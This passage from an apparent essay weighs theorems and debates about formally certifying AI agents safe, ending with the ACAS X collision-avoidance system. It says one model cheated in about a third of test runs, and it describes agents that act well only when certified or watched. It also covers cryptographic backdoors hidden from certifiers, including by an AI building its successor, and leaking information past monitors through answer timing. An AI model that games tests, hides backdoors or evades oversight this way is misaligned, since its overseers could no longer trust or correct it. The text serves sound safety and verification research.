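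In this simple model, the check is one line of arithmetic. The comparison with a huge POMDP applies to realistic versions, where both values come from a planning problem with many hidden variables. The paper uses the PSPACE-completeness of POMDP planning to support this comparison.

The PSPACE result is about finding the best policy. It would apply to the certifier if the agent were a perfect planner, because predicting a perfect planner means solving its planning problem. But a real agent can do only a limited amount of computation, and a verifier with its code can work out its next action with the same amount. The certifier then has to check a fixed policy, which may still be enormous, but checking it is a different problem from the one in the PSPACE result. A negative $\Delta$ would also be weak evidence about an imperfect agent, which might attempt a takeover that would leave it worse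 off.

A certifier can bound the incentive without computing exact values. The agent can't gain more from seizing control than an all-seeing agent could, and the best cooperative policy earns at least as much as any particular one. Suppose the all-seeing agent would get 40 from a takeover and some simple cooperative policy earns 45. Then $\Delta$ is at most −5, and the certifier has shown this without solving the POMDP. If the takeover bound exceeds the cooperative one, the method gives no answer. The paper's claim doesn't exclude this method, since it concerns exact verification without extra structure or "conservative sufficient conditions".

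### Checking every input

An agent that faces attackers should be safe on every input. Yao (2025) proves in *The Alignment Trap* that checking whether an agent meets this standard is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, a "no" answer always has a proof that is quick to check. Here, one harmful input proves that an agent is unsafe, but a safe agent may have no short proof of its safety.

The proof turns a logical formula with $m$ variables into an agent that reads $m$ bits. The agent acts safely if the bits make the formula true and harmfully if they make it false. It is therefore safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem. Yao assumes that the agents can implement any such formula and that the verifier must be right about every agent.

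Yao extends the result to agents that may fail on a fraction of inputs below $2^{-m}$. If the formula is false anywhere, the agent fails on at least one of its $2^m$ inputs, which already exceeds that tolerance. Yao expects society to demand a failure rate of at most one in a billion from high-stakes AI. At that rate, an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second would still fail about every 12 days. Yao places the one-in-a-billion tolerance in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system.

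The theorem covers a narrower range of tolerances as inputs get longer, because its limit, $2^{-m}$, shrinks. A tolerance of one in a billion is below that limit only for inputs of up to 29 bits. There are about 540 million 29-bit inputs, and a computer can try them all. For a 300-bit input, or about 37 characters, the theorem covers only tolerances below about $5\times10^{-91}$. Above the limit, an exact answer may still be hard to compute, but 3 billion random trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion.

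Yao answers this well by pointing out that attackers and capable AI systems search for harmful inputs rather than picking inputs at random, so the certifier has to show that no harmful input exists. With zero tolerance, the coNP result applies to inputs of any length.

The hardness theorem is about the worst agent for a given verifier. An attacker who finds the worst input for an existing agent doesn't make that agent hard to verify, but the agent's builder can. Yao describes a policy with a cryptographic backdoor, which does harm only when the input fits a secret key. A 256-bit key has about $10^{77}$ possible values, and finding the right one is as hard as breaking the cryptography. A company that wanted to deceive a certifier could build such an agent, and so could an AI that writes the code for its successor.

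Another of Yao's theorems states that neural networks that are safe by a required margin occupy zero volume in the space of all networks. Training would then almost never find one, which would leave nothing to certify. But the proof fails for any network whose margin is larger than required. Yao also assumes that the margin changes continuously with the network's weights, so all networks with sufficiently similar weights are safe too, and together they have a positive volume. In Yao's experiment, which used a looser standard of safety, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) passed. If the set of passing policies had zero volume, none would have.

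Agents that follow written principles raise a different problem, because the principles may be ambiguous. Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, considers terms that each have two possible meanings, with constraints on which meanings go together. Deciding whether any choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints is NP-complete.

In Young's example, an AI must be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. "Helpful" can mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests, "honest" can mean avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. An AI that does what users ask needs a record of the conversation, and one that corrects misconceptions must put users' interests above their requests. Five of the eight combinations of readings satisfy both constraints.

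Young's theorem is about the rulebook, and an agent could have a consistent reading of its principles and still ignore it. NP-completeness is also less of a problem for a certifier than coNP-completeness, because the developer can write down a consistent reading and the certifier can quickly check it against each constraint. Even without the developer's help, 30 ambiguous terms give only about a billion readings to check.

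Young also proposes the rule of thumb that an AI that responds to complex instructions at normal speed can't have fully verified its interpretation of them. The theorem doesn't support this for any particular AI, because it covers only the worst case. The example above takes at most eight tries, and a developer could have settled the interpretation in advance.

### Safe systems that a verifier must refuse

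A different group of arguments starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". A system is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

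Let $A$ be a system that judges whether programs eventually stop. Now write a program $G$ that asks $A$ about $G$ itself. If $A$ answers that $G$ stops, $G$ runs for ever, and otherwise $G$ stops at once. A safe $A$ can't answer "it stops", because that answer would make itself false. So $G$ stops. Anyone who trusts $A$ can follow this reasoning and knows that $G$ stops, but $A$ can never report it. (This version assumes that $A$ always finishes. The full proof doesn't.)

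With these definitions, the theorem is mostly about verifiers, since "safe" means what "sound" means for a verifier. The published version, Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, uses "accurate" instead of "safe" and "human-level reasoning" instead of "AGI", and extends the proof to harmful behaviour. Like the agent that Franco and Gershenson described to defeat predictors, the program does the opposite of the verifier's verdict, so it does harm only if the verifier certifies it as harmless. A sound verifier therefore cannot certify it, so the program does nothing and is harmless.

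This shows that a sound verifier must refuse some harmless program, but few people would mind if it refused this one. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, "somewhat more speculatively", that general-purpose systems might make such self-referential calls in practice. A realistic example would be an agent that behaves well until it is certified, and people would want the verifier to refuse that agent too.

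Restricting the verifier to finite problems doesn't remove the limit. Panigrahy and Sharan consider graphs with $T$ nodes, where a short program describes the connections, and ask whether one node can be reached from another. A certifier faces the same question when looking for a path to a bad state. For every sound, trusted verifier that doesn't randomise, there is a graph where a short proof shows that the target is unreachable, but the verifier must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost $T$ steps. Allowing the system to answer with probabilities that may be off by up to 0.25 doesn't help. These hardness proofs give only a specially built example for each verifier, though, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the system could solve a vast number of interesting cases.

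Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a much broader limit. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity, whereas the record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Hasan encodes a single decision of an AI system as a string $x$ that contains the input, the output and the policy that the output must obey. The theorem is that for any sound set of proof rules and all large enough $n$, no statement of this form has a proof:

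$$x \text{ complies with the policy, and } K(x) > n.$$

To see why, suppose the rules could prove such a statement for $n$ equal to a million. A program could search all possible proofs until it found one of such a statement, and then print the $x$ in it. The program needs only the proof rules and the number $n$, which takes 20 bits to write. If the rules take a few thousand bits, $x$ has a description far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the statement.

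Hasan's argument does not establish its conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions of high complexity. The argument is about proving that a decision is both compliant and highly complex. The obstacle is the claim about complexity, since Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that such claims have no proofs beyond some limit. A certifier only needs to prove compliance. Suppose a car's camera produces ten million bits of noisy image, the output is a speed of 30 kilometres per hour, and the policy sets a limit of 50. The record as a whole is extremely complex, but the verifier only has to compare 30 with 50. The same is true of every policy that a computer can check from the input and output, which would include a minimum stopping distance, one of Hasan's examples.

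Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each decision. This is sensible, but it works only if the proofs exist, and Hasan's conclusion would mean that some compliant decisions have no such proof.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

A certificate for an agent may no longer apply once the agent changes its own code. Gumbau Mezquita models such changes with an update rule that turns each program into its next version, and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update preserves its safety status. The proof uses Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

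The result requires an update rule that makes at least one safe program unsafe. The update's effect must also depend only on what the program computes, not on how it is written. Ordinary training doesn't meet this second condition, because two neural networks with different weights can compute the same function but change differently when trained on the same data.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, and that such systems are no longer general. But the theorem is about an algorithm that must give an answer for every program, while a certifier may need to verify only one. Suppose an assistant learns a new word every day, and a monitor that no update can alter blocks all file deletions. One proof about the monitor shows that the assistant will never delete a file, even though the assistant keeps changing.

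Another option is to let the agent adopt a new version only with a proof that it meets the same specification. The update rule then never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem doesn't apply. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting updates avoids the result but sacrifices some self-improvement. An agent under this rule would have to reject every improvement it couldn't prove safe.

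Gumbau Mezquita argues that having one AI supervise another doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor that can judge a general AI must itself be general, and would then need certification too. This is a fair objection to a supervisor that works out for itself whether the other AI is safe. It doesn't apply to a proof checker a few hundred lines long, because the supervised AI does the hard work of finding the proof.

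Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a verifier that sees only finitely many of a system's responses can be fooled at every stage of the system's development. The system can behave well on the inputs the verifier checks and badly on the others. This is a serious objection to relying on tests alone, but a verifier that reads code can cover infinitely many inputs. If a program does nothing except print its input in capital letters, anyone who reads it can see that it never deletes a file.

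Delay remains a difficulty. If an agent starts using a new version before the check finishes, it runs uncertified until then. The operator can make it wait, but this causes substantial delays if checks are slow and updates are frequent.

### Designing systems so that a proof exists

In reply to all arguments of this kind, Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provably safe AI, says that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary software because they can design their systems to be verifiable. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts, but a programmer who uses only loops with a fixed number of repetitions knows that the program will halt. If the designer writes the proof along with the program, the verifier only has to check it, and none of the theorems above rules this out.

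The same approach deals with Yao's backdoor. A certifier who inspects a finished agent may never find the secret key. But if the developer has to supply a proof that no input triggers harm, the backdoor makes that claim false, so it can't be proved under sound rules. The certifier can refuse the agent without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

Designing a system for verification can make it less capable, as happened with the image classifiers that were easiest to verify. Omohundro mainly wants to apply the approach to the software, cryptography and hardware that a hostile AI might attack. This would limit the damage an AI could do through those systems, but it wouldn't certify the AI.

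Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, makes a similar proposal for robots. Hardware would limit a robot's speed, force and reach regardless of what its software did, just as a circuit breaker responds to the current regardless of anyone's intentions. Young's reasons are only partly computational, since Young also argues that no written specification can capture everything people mean by "harm", a limit that faster computers wouldn't remove.

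### The price of refusing what has no proof

Gumbau Mezquita describes a trilemma in which no verifier for general AI can be sound, complete and fast at once. Certifiers can give up completeness and refuse to certify any system they can't prove safe in the time available. The theorems don't establish how many safe systems this would exclude, and the number varies a lot in practice.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes certificates for software built around language models. One concerns how much an edit to a text can change the text's numerical representation. This certificate is sound everywhere, but it applies only if a certain inequality holds. In tests on a question-answering benchmark, the inequality held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries, which are the kind of input an attacker might send.

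If an agent needs approval for every action, longer tasks are more likely to meet a refusal. If a verifier approves 99% of safe actions and refusals are independent, a task of 100 safe actions finishes without a refusal only 37% of the time. At an approval rate of 25%, even a task of ten safe actions would almost never do so. The agent may find another route that the verifier can approve, but the task then takes longer.

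Defenders of the hardness argument can say that none of this applies to the systems people are worried about. Developers trained today's leading agents to be capable and didn't design them for verification. No current tool can prove a broad safety claim about these agents, so a regulator who required a proof would reject all of them.

This is a fair description of the situation in 2026, but the hardness theorems don't explain it. A verifier may fail to certify an agent because the agent is unsafe, because nobody has found a proof yet, or because every proof is too long to write down. For many claims about language models, the most likely reason is that the claim is false. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about a third of runs in one test environment, so no verifier should certify that it never cheats. Better tools and training methods may lead to proofs nobody has found yet. Computation would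 be the obstacle only if every proof were too long, and nobody has shown this for any agent in use.

A regulator who refuses to certify an agent doesn't have to ban it. The agent can still work behind a certified monitor, or write software that comes with its own proofs.

The hardness results do mean that a certifier can't promise to recognise every safe agent, and that nobody can promise to predict the effect of every change an agent might make to itself. So if an agent can rewrite itself without restriction, its certificate has to lapse with each change. The backdoor example matters most where a developer, or an AI that helps to build its successor, wants to hide something. Inspecting the finished agent may then be hopeless, so the certifier has to require a proof from the developer, who needs to plan for it before training starts.

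## Judging the argument that open environments make hardness irrelevant

A developer who supplies a proof with an agent still has to specify the environment the proof covers. Critics of formal verification think the attempt fails at this step. If they are right, the difficulty of analysing MDPs and POMDPs hardly matters, because the theorems about it assume a complete written model. Nobody has an MDP of the internet or of human society, so verification would stop before computation time became a problem.

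The critics mainly target *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which proposes building powerful AI that provably meets human requirements. Tegmark and Omohundro expect this to become feasible soon and call it the only path that guarantees control. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says the proofs should make harm impossible under the laws of physics, however clever the adversary is.

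### Missing rules and missing measurements

Andrew Dickson's August 2024 post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* sets out the objection at length. A proof derives conclusions from a complete set of rules. Programs have such rules, but Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology don't. Even with the rules, a prover would need to know the starting state of the relevant part of the world, and usually nobody can measure it well enough.

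Dickson gives the Mars rover Perseverance as one example. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

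Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus does to people is to simulate the virus and a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A body has about 36 trillion cells, so even if they were all that simple, simulating a body for one year would take about $10^{18}$ times as much computation. Storing detailed measurements would also be hard. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that level of detail, a whole brain would fill about 1.4 billion one-terabyte disks.

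Most of these figures measure computation and storage, so they don't show that computation is irrelevant. Nobody has a trustworthy model of the body, partly because a faithful one would be too big to run. But its size comes from the number of cells, and it would still be too big even if every POMDP were easy to solve.

Dickson also argues that if it were practical to prove that a drone can't crash, somebody would already have done it, because the proof would be worth a lot of money. A commenter replied by pointing to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that researchers formally verified in 2015 and that the US aviation regulator has since deployed. That proof does concern the motion of physical objects, but it covers only part of the problem and assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to the system's instructions and have no mechanical faults.

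In another comment, Martinez Suñe objected that supporters of "guaranteed safe AI", the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues, want to bound the probability of harm and don't promise a failure rate of zero. Dickson answered that even a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would be too high for a DNA synthesiser, and that a weak guarantee would probably require almost as detailed a model as a strong one. This answer doesn't address limits such as one in a million, which are above zero but low enough to be useful. Such a low limit is still demanding, because the certifier has to keep the risk of model error even lower.

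### Moving the problem

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, describes a gap at each step from the properties people want to the specification, the implementation and reality. A proof may close the gap between specification and implementation, but not the one between implementation and reality. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that adding a world model moves this problem without solving it, and that developers would do better to spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

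Hatfield-Dodds does treat computation as relevant. The talk's first objection is that even a small language model has far too many weights for current verification tools. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) largely agrees, but points out that the approach doesn't require verifying the weights. Instead, a verifier checks the AI's outputs against the world model, so the quality of that model becomes the main issue.

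The talk's example is the DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds reads Tegmark and Omohundro as proposing that these machines prove each sequence safe for humans, and compares this to demanding a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and the proof would also need quantum chemistry.

Omohundro replied that the proposal was much simpler. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would make only those. Certifying such a machine requires a model of its electronics and of the ways somebody might tamper with them, but no model of the human body.

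This reply works because it narrows the certificate's claim to whether the machine keeps to the list. The board's judgement about biology stays outside the proof. As Hatfield-Dodds says, this moves the problem, but it moves to the kind of committee that already approves work in high-security laboratories. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the narrow claim when they count synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens among the easier early tasks, but they also mention a broader one when they suggest specifications that limit how harmful an AI-designed molecule can be. The objection is much stronger against the broader claim.

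Ammann suggests a way to prove, without simulating a body, that a virus can't infect people. A certifier could pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair can let the virus in. With 30 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins, that would take 150,000 simulations, each of a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. The method over-approximates the danger, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

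Ammann accepts that the full plan is too hard for current technology. The check also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions that somebody could instead use a gene-editing tool to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. That sequence might pass a test for proteins that help a virus enter cells.

### A bug in somebody else's database

An environment can make certification difficult even if it contains no physics or biology. One commenter on Dickson's post, who supports programs that carry their own proofs, asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in an old MySQL server somewhere on the internet. Each request might look harmless, and only a particular sequence of them would cause damage.

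Here the environment is software. Anyone with a copy of the server can run it and reproduce a bug exactly, but nobody knows how to write the specification. "The program never affects anything" is easy to formalise, but it rules out every useful program. "The program never triggers a bug" has no formal meaning until somebody defines a bug. The server always runs its code as written, so a bug is a departure from what people intended, and nobody has written down those intentions for all the software on the internet.

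If somebody did write them down for this one server, the certifier would have both a model, which is the server's code, and a specification. The certifier would then have to check every sequence of requests that the program could send, which is undecidable for programs in general and may be extremely slow for a real server with finite memory. So in this example hardness is irrelevant only while the specification is missing.

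Verifying the server would be more practical. Its developers have the code and know what they intended. If they prove that no sequence of requests can corrupt the data, the proof covers every program that might connect, much as ARIA hopes to prove remote-login software safe against any incoming bytes. But an agent's author still can't certify the agent's effect on unverified servers.

### No model, no specification or no way to validate them

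People who call the world too open for verification may mean that nobody has a model of it, that nobody can specify what counts as harm, or that nobody can show that the model and specification are right. These problems need different remedies.

With a new virus, it is fairly clear that illness counts as harm, but the main thing missing is a model that can predict which sequences will cause it. More science, better measurements and faster computers would help.

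A chatbot that must never misinform anyone also lacks a specification. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people. Even a perfect model of every reader's mind wouldn't settle whether this counts as misinformation. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Changing the rule to forbid advice that the AI believes is harmful would require finding out what the AI believes, and people would still disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable AI optimises for it.

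The behaviour of a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than that of its parts. For example, engineers can state formally that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally define which camera images show one.

Memory chips have both a model and a specification, and the difficulty is validating the model. Engineers model a chip as a grid of cells, each of which holds 0 or 1 until a program writes to it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses certain cells so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. A proof about the grid is still correct, but the chip no longer behaves like the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. A physical model of the chip could account for Rowhammer, but somebody would then have to validate that model too.

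Dickson raises another validation problem, how a buyer can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, but accepts that the buyer must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

Unlimited computing power would help with the virus if someone could also measure the body, but it wouldn't define misinformation or show that a buyer has the right machine. So the argument that hardness is irrelevant is strongest when the specification is missing or nobody can validate what the certifier has.

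### Known physics and working bridges

Omohundro argues that physics does have a complete set of rules. Following the physicist Sean Carroll, he says that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience, at energies up to about $10^{11}$ electronvolts. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts.

Another commenter objected that nobody can calculate what these theories imply for most everyday things. Someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, couldn't predict the kinds of ice that form under pressure. Engineers use approximations that suit one type of problem, fit them to measurements and add safety margins for whatever they have missed. A third commenter defended Omohundro on the grounds that physicists generally know what each approximation leaves out, but said the critics were probably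 right about formal verification. Complete laws don't give a certifier a usable model if nobody can work out what they imply for the system being certified.

Omohundro is on firmer ground in pointing out that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. Take a mass $m$ on a frictionless spring of stiffness $k$, at distance $x$ from its resting point and moving at speed $v$. Its total energy never changes:

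$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2.$$

Neither term can be negative, so the distance cannot exceed $\sqrt{2E/k}$. If the stiffness is 100 newtons per metre and the energy is at most half a joule, the mass stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point. The certifier doesn't need to know where the mass started or calculate its path.

For systems like the spring, the example answers Dickson's demand for complete measurements. Ammann makes the same point more generally. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be accurate without being exact. But somebody has to find a bound that is both true and useful. Conservation of energy provides one for the spring, but nobody knows of a similar law for how people respond to advice.

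Bridges are Omohundro's main evidence that engineers already have dependable models. There are about five million bridges, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. A proof assistant could check that a new design follows the engineers' rules, so nobody would have to trust the designer's word. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. So, given time, people can model a complicated physical system well.

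The commenter who raised the example of ice replied that these rules work because designers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to fall could follow every rule and still build in a flaw. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. So the safety record of bridges is weak evidence about designs by an untrusted AI.

Omohundro also brought up the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 when a container ship lost power and hit it, killing six people. He wants formally guaranteed limits on such failures throughout a country's infrastructure. A commenter asked what model of the ship would have revealed the danger. A circuit diagram leaves out power supply failures, and a model of every atom is too detailed for anyone to prove anything useful. An engineer has to choose a level of detail in between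 and list the ways the supply can fail, and the proof then covers only those failures.

### Explicit assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every AI safety method relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model only makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers testing, because a tester assumes that the trials resemble real use, and this assumption can fail as badly as any model. Once an assumption is written down, other people can criticise it, and a monitor can check some assumptions while the agent runs.

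But people can write down only the assumptions they notice. A certifier who forgets the staircase won't record the assumption that there isn't one, so it stays as hidden as it would be in a set of tests. Ammann quotes a comment by Tom Dietterich that proving safety in an open world would require a perfect measure of our own uncertainty, which is impossible. Leaving some quantities open in the model helps with the uncertainties its authors know about, but it doesn't reveal the others.

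Dalrymple and colleagues go further, saying that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any method. This is doubtful where people would accept less than a proof. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin was reasonably safe long before anyone knew how it worked. They had to assume that future patients would resemble past ones, but a verifier couldn't have derived the drug's safety from that assumption. The claim is more plausible for an agent that behaves differently when it suspects a test, because its past behavior is then poor evidence of how it will behave in future.

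The reply is also only a comparison with other methods. If all methods depend on uncertain assumptions, that is a reason to fund work on this one, and Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment. But it is not a reason for a regulator to accept a particular certificate.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring deployed systems for anomalies but says monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This seems too harsh, because a monitor can reveal that the model behind the guarantee has failed. The alarm may come too late, however, as with Fulton and Platzer's car.

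Ammann describes a design that partly deals with this, and with Dickson's prediction that guarantees will cover only short periods. A simple backup controller can take over from the advanced one. Before each step, the verifier looks two steps ahead and checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety. If not, the backup takes over at once. Each check covers only a moment, but repeated successful checks can keep the system safe for as long as it runs, if the model is right. The design suits a machine with a safe state to return to. It doesn't help once an agent has emailed a secret to a stranger, because no backup controller can get the secret back.

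### What a dangerous plan requires

Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that in many of the worst scenarios, an AI makes complicated plans and carries them out very reliably. It could do this only if the world were fairly predictable, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives this idea some mathematical support, since it shows that a certifier can recover transition probabilities from a capable agent's choices.

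However, an attacker needs to predict much less than a certifier does, because the attacker needs only one plan that works, while the certifier has to rule out all of them. An AI can choose a plan that passes only through parts of the world it understands, correct mistakes along the way and try again after a failure. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.05, independently of the others, and failure carries no penalty. Then at least one of 100 attempts succeeds with probability $1-0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%, even though the AI can't predict how any single attempt will turn out.

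A certifier may also be unable to obtain a model that is possible in principle. The model might exist only inside an AI that nobody trusts, or be ready only after the danger has arrived. Dickson expects that only a superintelligent AI could speed up modelling enough to matter, and that by then it would be too late. Ammann expects ordinary AI assistants to help experts write models well before then.

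An AI can also do serious damage by accident, such as wiping the wrong database, without an accurate model of anything. Dalrymple and colleagues limit their claim to many of the most concerning scenarios, so accidents don't refute it, but a certificate has to cover accidents too.

### Where the dispute stood in 2025 and 2026

By early 2025, the two sides agreed more on what the approach can cover. Ammann recommends it for areas that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains. Ammann doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. Ammann also thinks it is less suitable where outcomes depend on what particular individuals do.

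This concession supports the critics' argument when it is applied to chatbots but limits it elsewhere. A power grid with hundreds of switches is subject to state explosion, so complexity matters a great deal in the areas where Ammann expects good models.

Hatfield-Dodds replied that advocates talk about closed, well-understood areas when asked whether the approach is feasible, and about the urgent risks of advanced AI when asked why it matters. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks useful over-approximations aren't feasible and calls the approach vaporware. Another commenter thought it was unfair to call it that less than a year after the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues.

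Somebody else asked how to over-approximate human psychology. A commenter suggested assuming that nobody can manipulate a person with fewer than $N$ bits of information. This builds on Ammann's idea of requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI can then choose only whether to give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit each time. People would stop using the system before receiving $N$ bits.

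The suggestion is attractive because it needs no theory of persuasion. But nobody knows a safe value of $N$, and an AI could send extra information by varying how long it takes to answer. Most requests for advice also have no single correct answer, and a page of ordinary text contains thousands of bits.

Meanwhile, AI has made proofs about software much easier to produce. In a November 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI's success rate at proving that existing code meets its specification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When the AI also had to write the program, it succeeded in 27% of cases in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification. People still wrote the specifications in these harder tests. These results fit Dickson's prediction that AI would help more with proofs than with models and specifications. Advocates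 also still treat modelling as unfinished. One of the guiding research questions in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* is how to expand the types of systems that people can formally model.

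## Finding which obstacle stops a given certificate

A power grid may have too many states for a verifier to work through, even when engineers know how every switch behaves. A chatbot's effect on its readers has no trustworthy model of any size. Which obstacle comes first therefore depends on the certificate, and a certifier can find out by imagining each obstacle removed in turn:

- The belief question: if computation were free and every decision problem solvable, would people have good reason to believe the certificate?
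- The time question: if somebody handed over a correct environment model, would the check finish?

| Believed, given free computation? | Finished, given a correct model? | What stops the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Complexity |
| No | Yes | The model |
| No | No | Both |
| Yes | Yes | Neither |

If both answers are yes, the certifier should run the check. The system may still fail, either because it is unsafe or because the verifier's conditions are stricter than necessary.

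Both questions need a precise claim, and the time question also needs a deadline. A check that takes 300 years doesn't help a company that wants to release an agent next month. The imaginary model should also come with a specification, or the verifier has nothing to check it against. If nobody can say what counts as harm, the answer to the belief question is no, and better measurements of the world won't change that.

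Free computation would speed up the check and could also help build the model, for instance by simulating chemistry from the laws of physics. The belief question is therefore about what would still be missing after people had computed everything that follows from their data.

Often the answer is "partly", and then changing one thing at a time helps identify the obstacle. For the robot on the grid, a slightly wider interval for the success rate of each move turned a pass into a fail, so the obstacle is the model. Suppose instead that nobody disputes the model and the limit on harm is 0.001. If the verifier's bound falls from 0.02 after an hour to 0.008 after a day and 0.003 after a week, the obstacle is complexity.

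### Easy to check or easy to trust

Both questions have to be about the same model. A certifier who answers the belief question about a detailed model and the time question about a simple one will answer yes to both but still have no certificate.

Suppose engineers describe a factory by 10 variables, such as temperatures and pressures, and divide each into 10 levels. That gives $10^{10}$ states. At a billion states per second, a verifier can go through them all in ten seconds, and storing one eight-byte number per state takes 80 gigabytes. With 20 variables there are $10^{20}$ states, so one pass takes about 3,200 years and the numbers fill 800 million one-terabyte disks.

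The model may need the extra variables to be accurate enough to trust. Suppose the small model leaves out ten variables that sometimes matter, so at each step, if it has been right so far, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. For the large model, that chance is about one in a million. Over 1,000 steps, the guaranteed chance of staying right is about 0.37 for the small model and 0.999 for the large one. The engineers would trust a certificate based on the large model, but they can compute only the one based on the small model, which they have little reason to trust.

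They could keep all 20 variables and use only three levels for each. That gives about 3.5 billion states, fewer than in the small model. But "medium pressure" then covers a third of the pressure range. If the boiler's limit lies inside that third, a sound verifier has to treat every medium pressure as dangerous.

The engineers could also keep the small model and let the ten missing variables take any value at any moment. This over-approximation is quick to check, and a pass would be believable, but the verifier may reject a safe factory because the model lets a cooling pump fail and recover at the worst times. To rule that behavior out, the engineers have to learn more about the factory.

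The trade-off doesn't always hold. Sometimes the missing variables don't matter, like the lamps in the robot's building, and sometimes one line of algebra covers infinitely many states. Certification works best in systems with this kind of structure.

### ACAS X, where a good model exists

After a series of mid-air collisions, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing a warning system for aircraft in the 1970s. Its successor, ACAS X, is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, but never to turn. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) analysed a version still in development, with funding from the FAA.

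ACAS X is built around a table that scores each possible piece of advice in each situation. Mykel Kochenderfer and James Chryssanthacopoulos described its design in a 2010 report for MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The designers modeled an encounter between aircraft as an MDP, with a large penalty for near collisions and a small one for each alert, and solved it for the highest expected score. They penalized alerts because pilots won't accept a system that interrupts them too often.

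In flight, the sensors only estimate where the other aircraft is, so the problem is a POMDP. The designers computed the table as if the state were visible, rather than solving the POMDP exactly, and the aircraft looks up its estimates in that table. The resulting policy may not be optimal, but it is fixed, and a certifier only has to check it.

ACAS X interpolates between the entries in its table, which divides the possible situations into more than 29 million regions. Jeannin and colleagues found it intractable to put all this directly into a theorem prover that reasons about continuous motion. They instead worked out when each piece of advice is safe, independently of the table, and then compared the results with the table.

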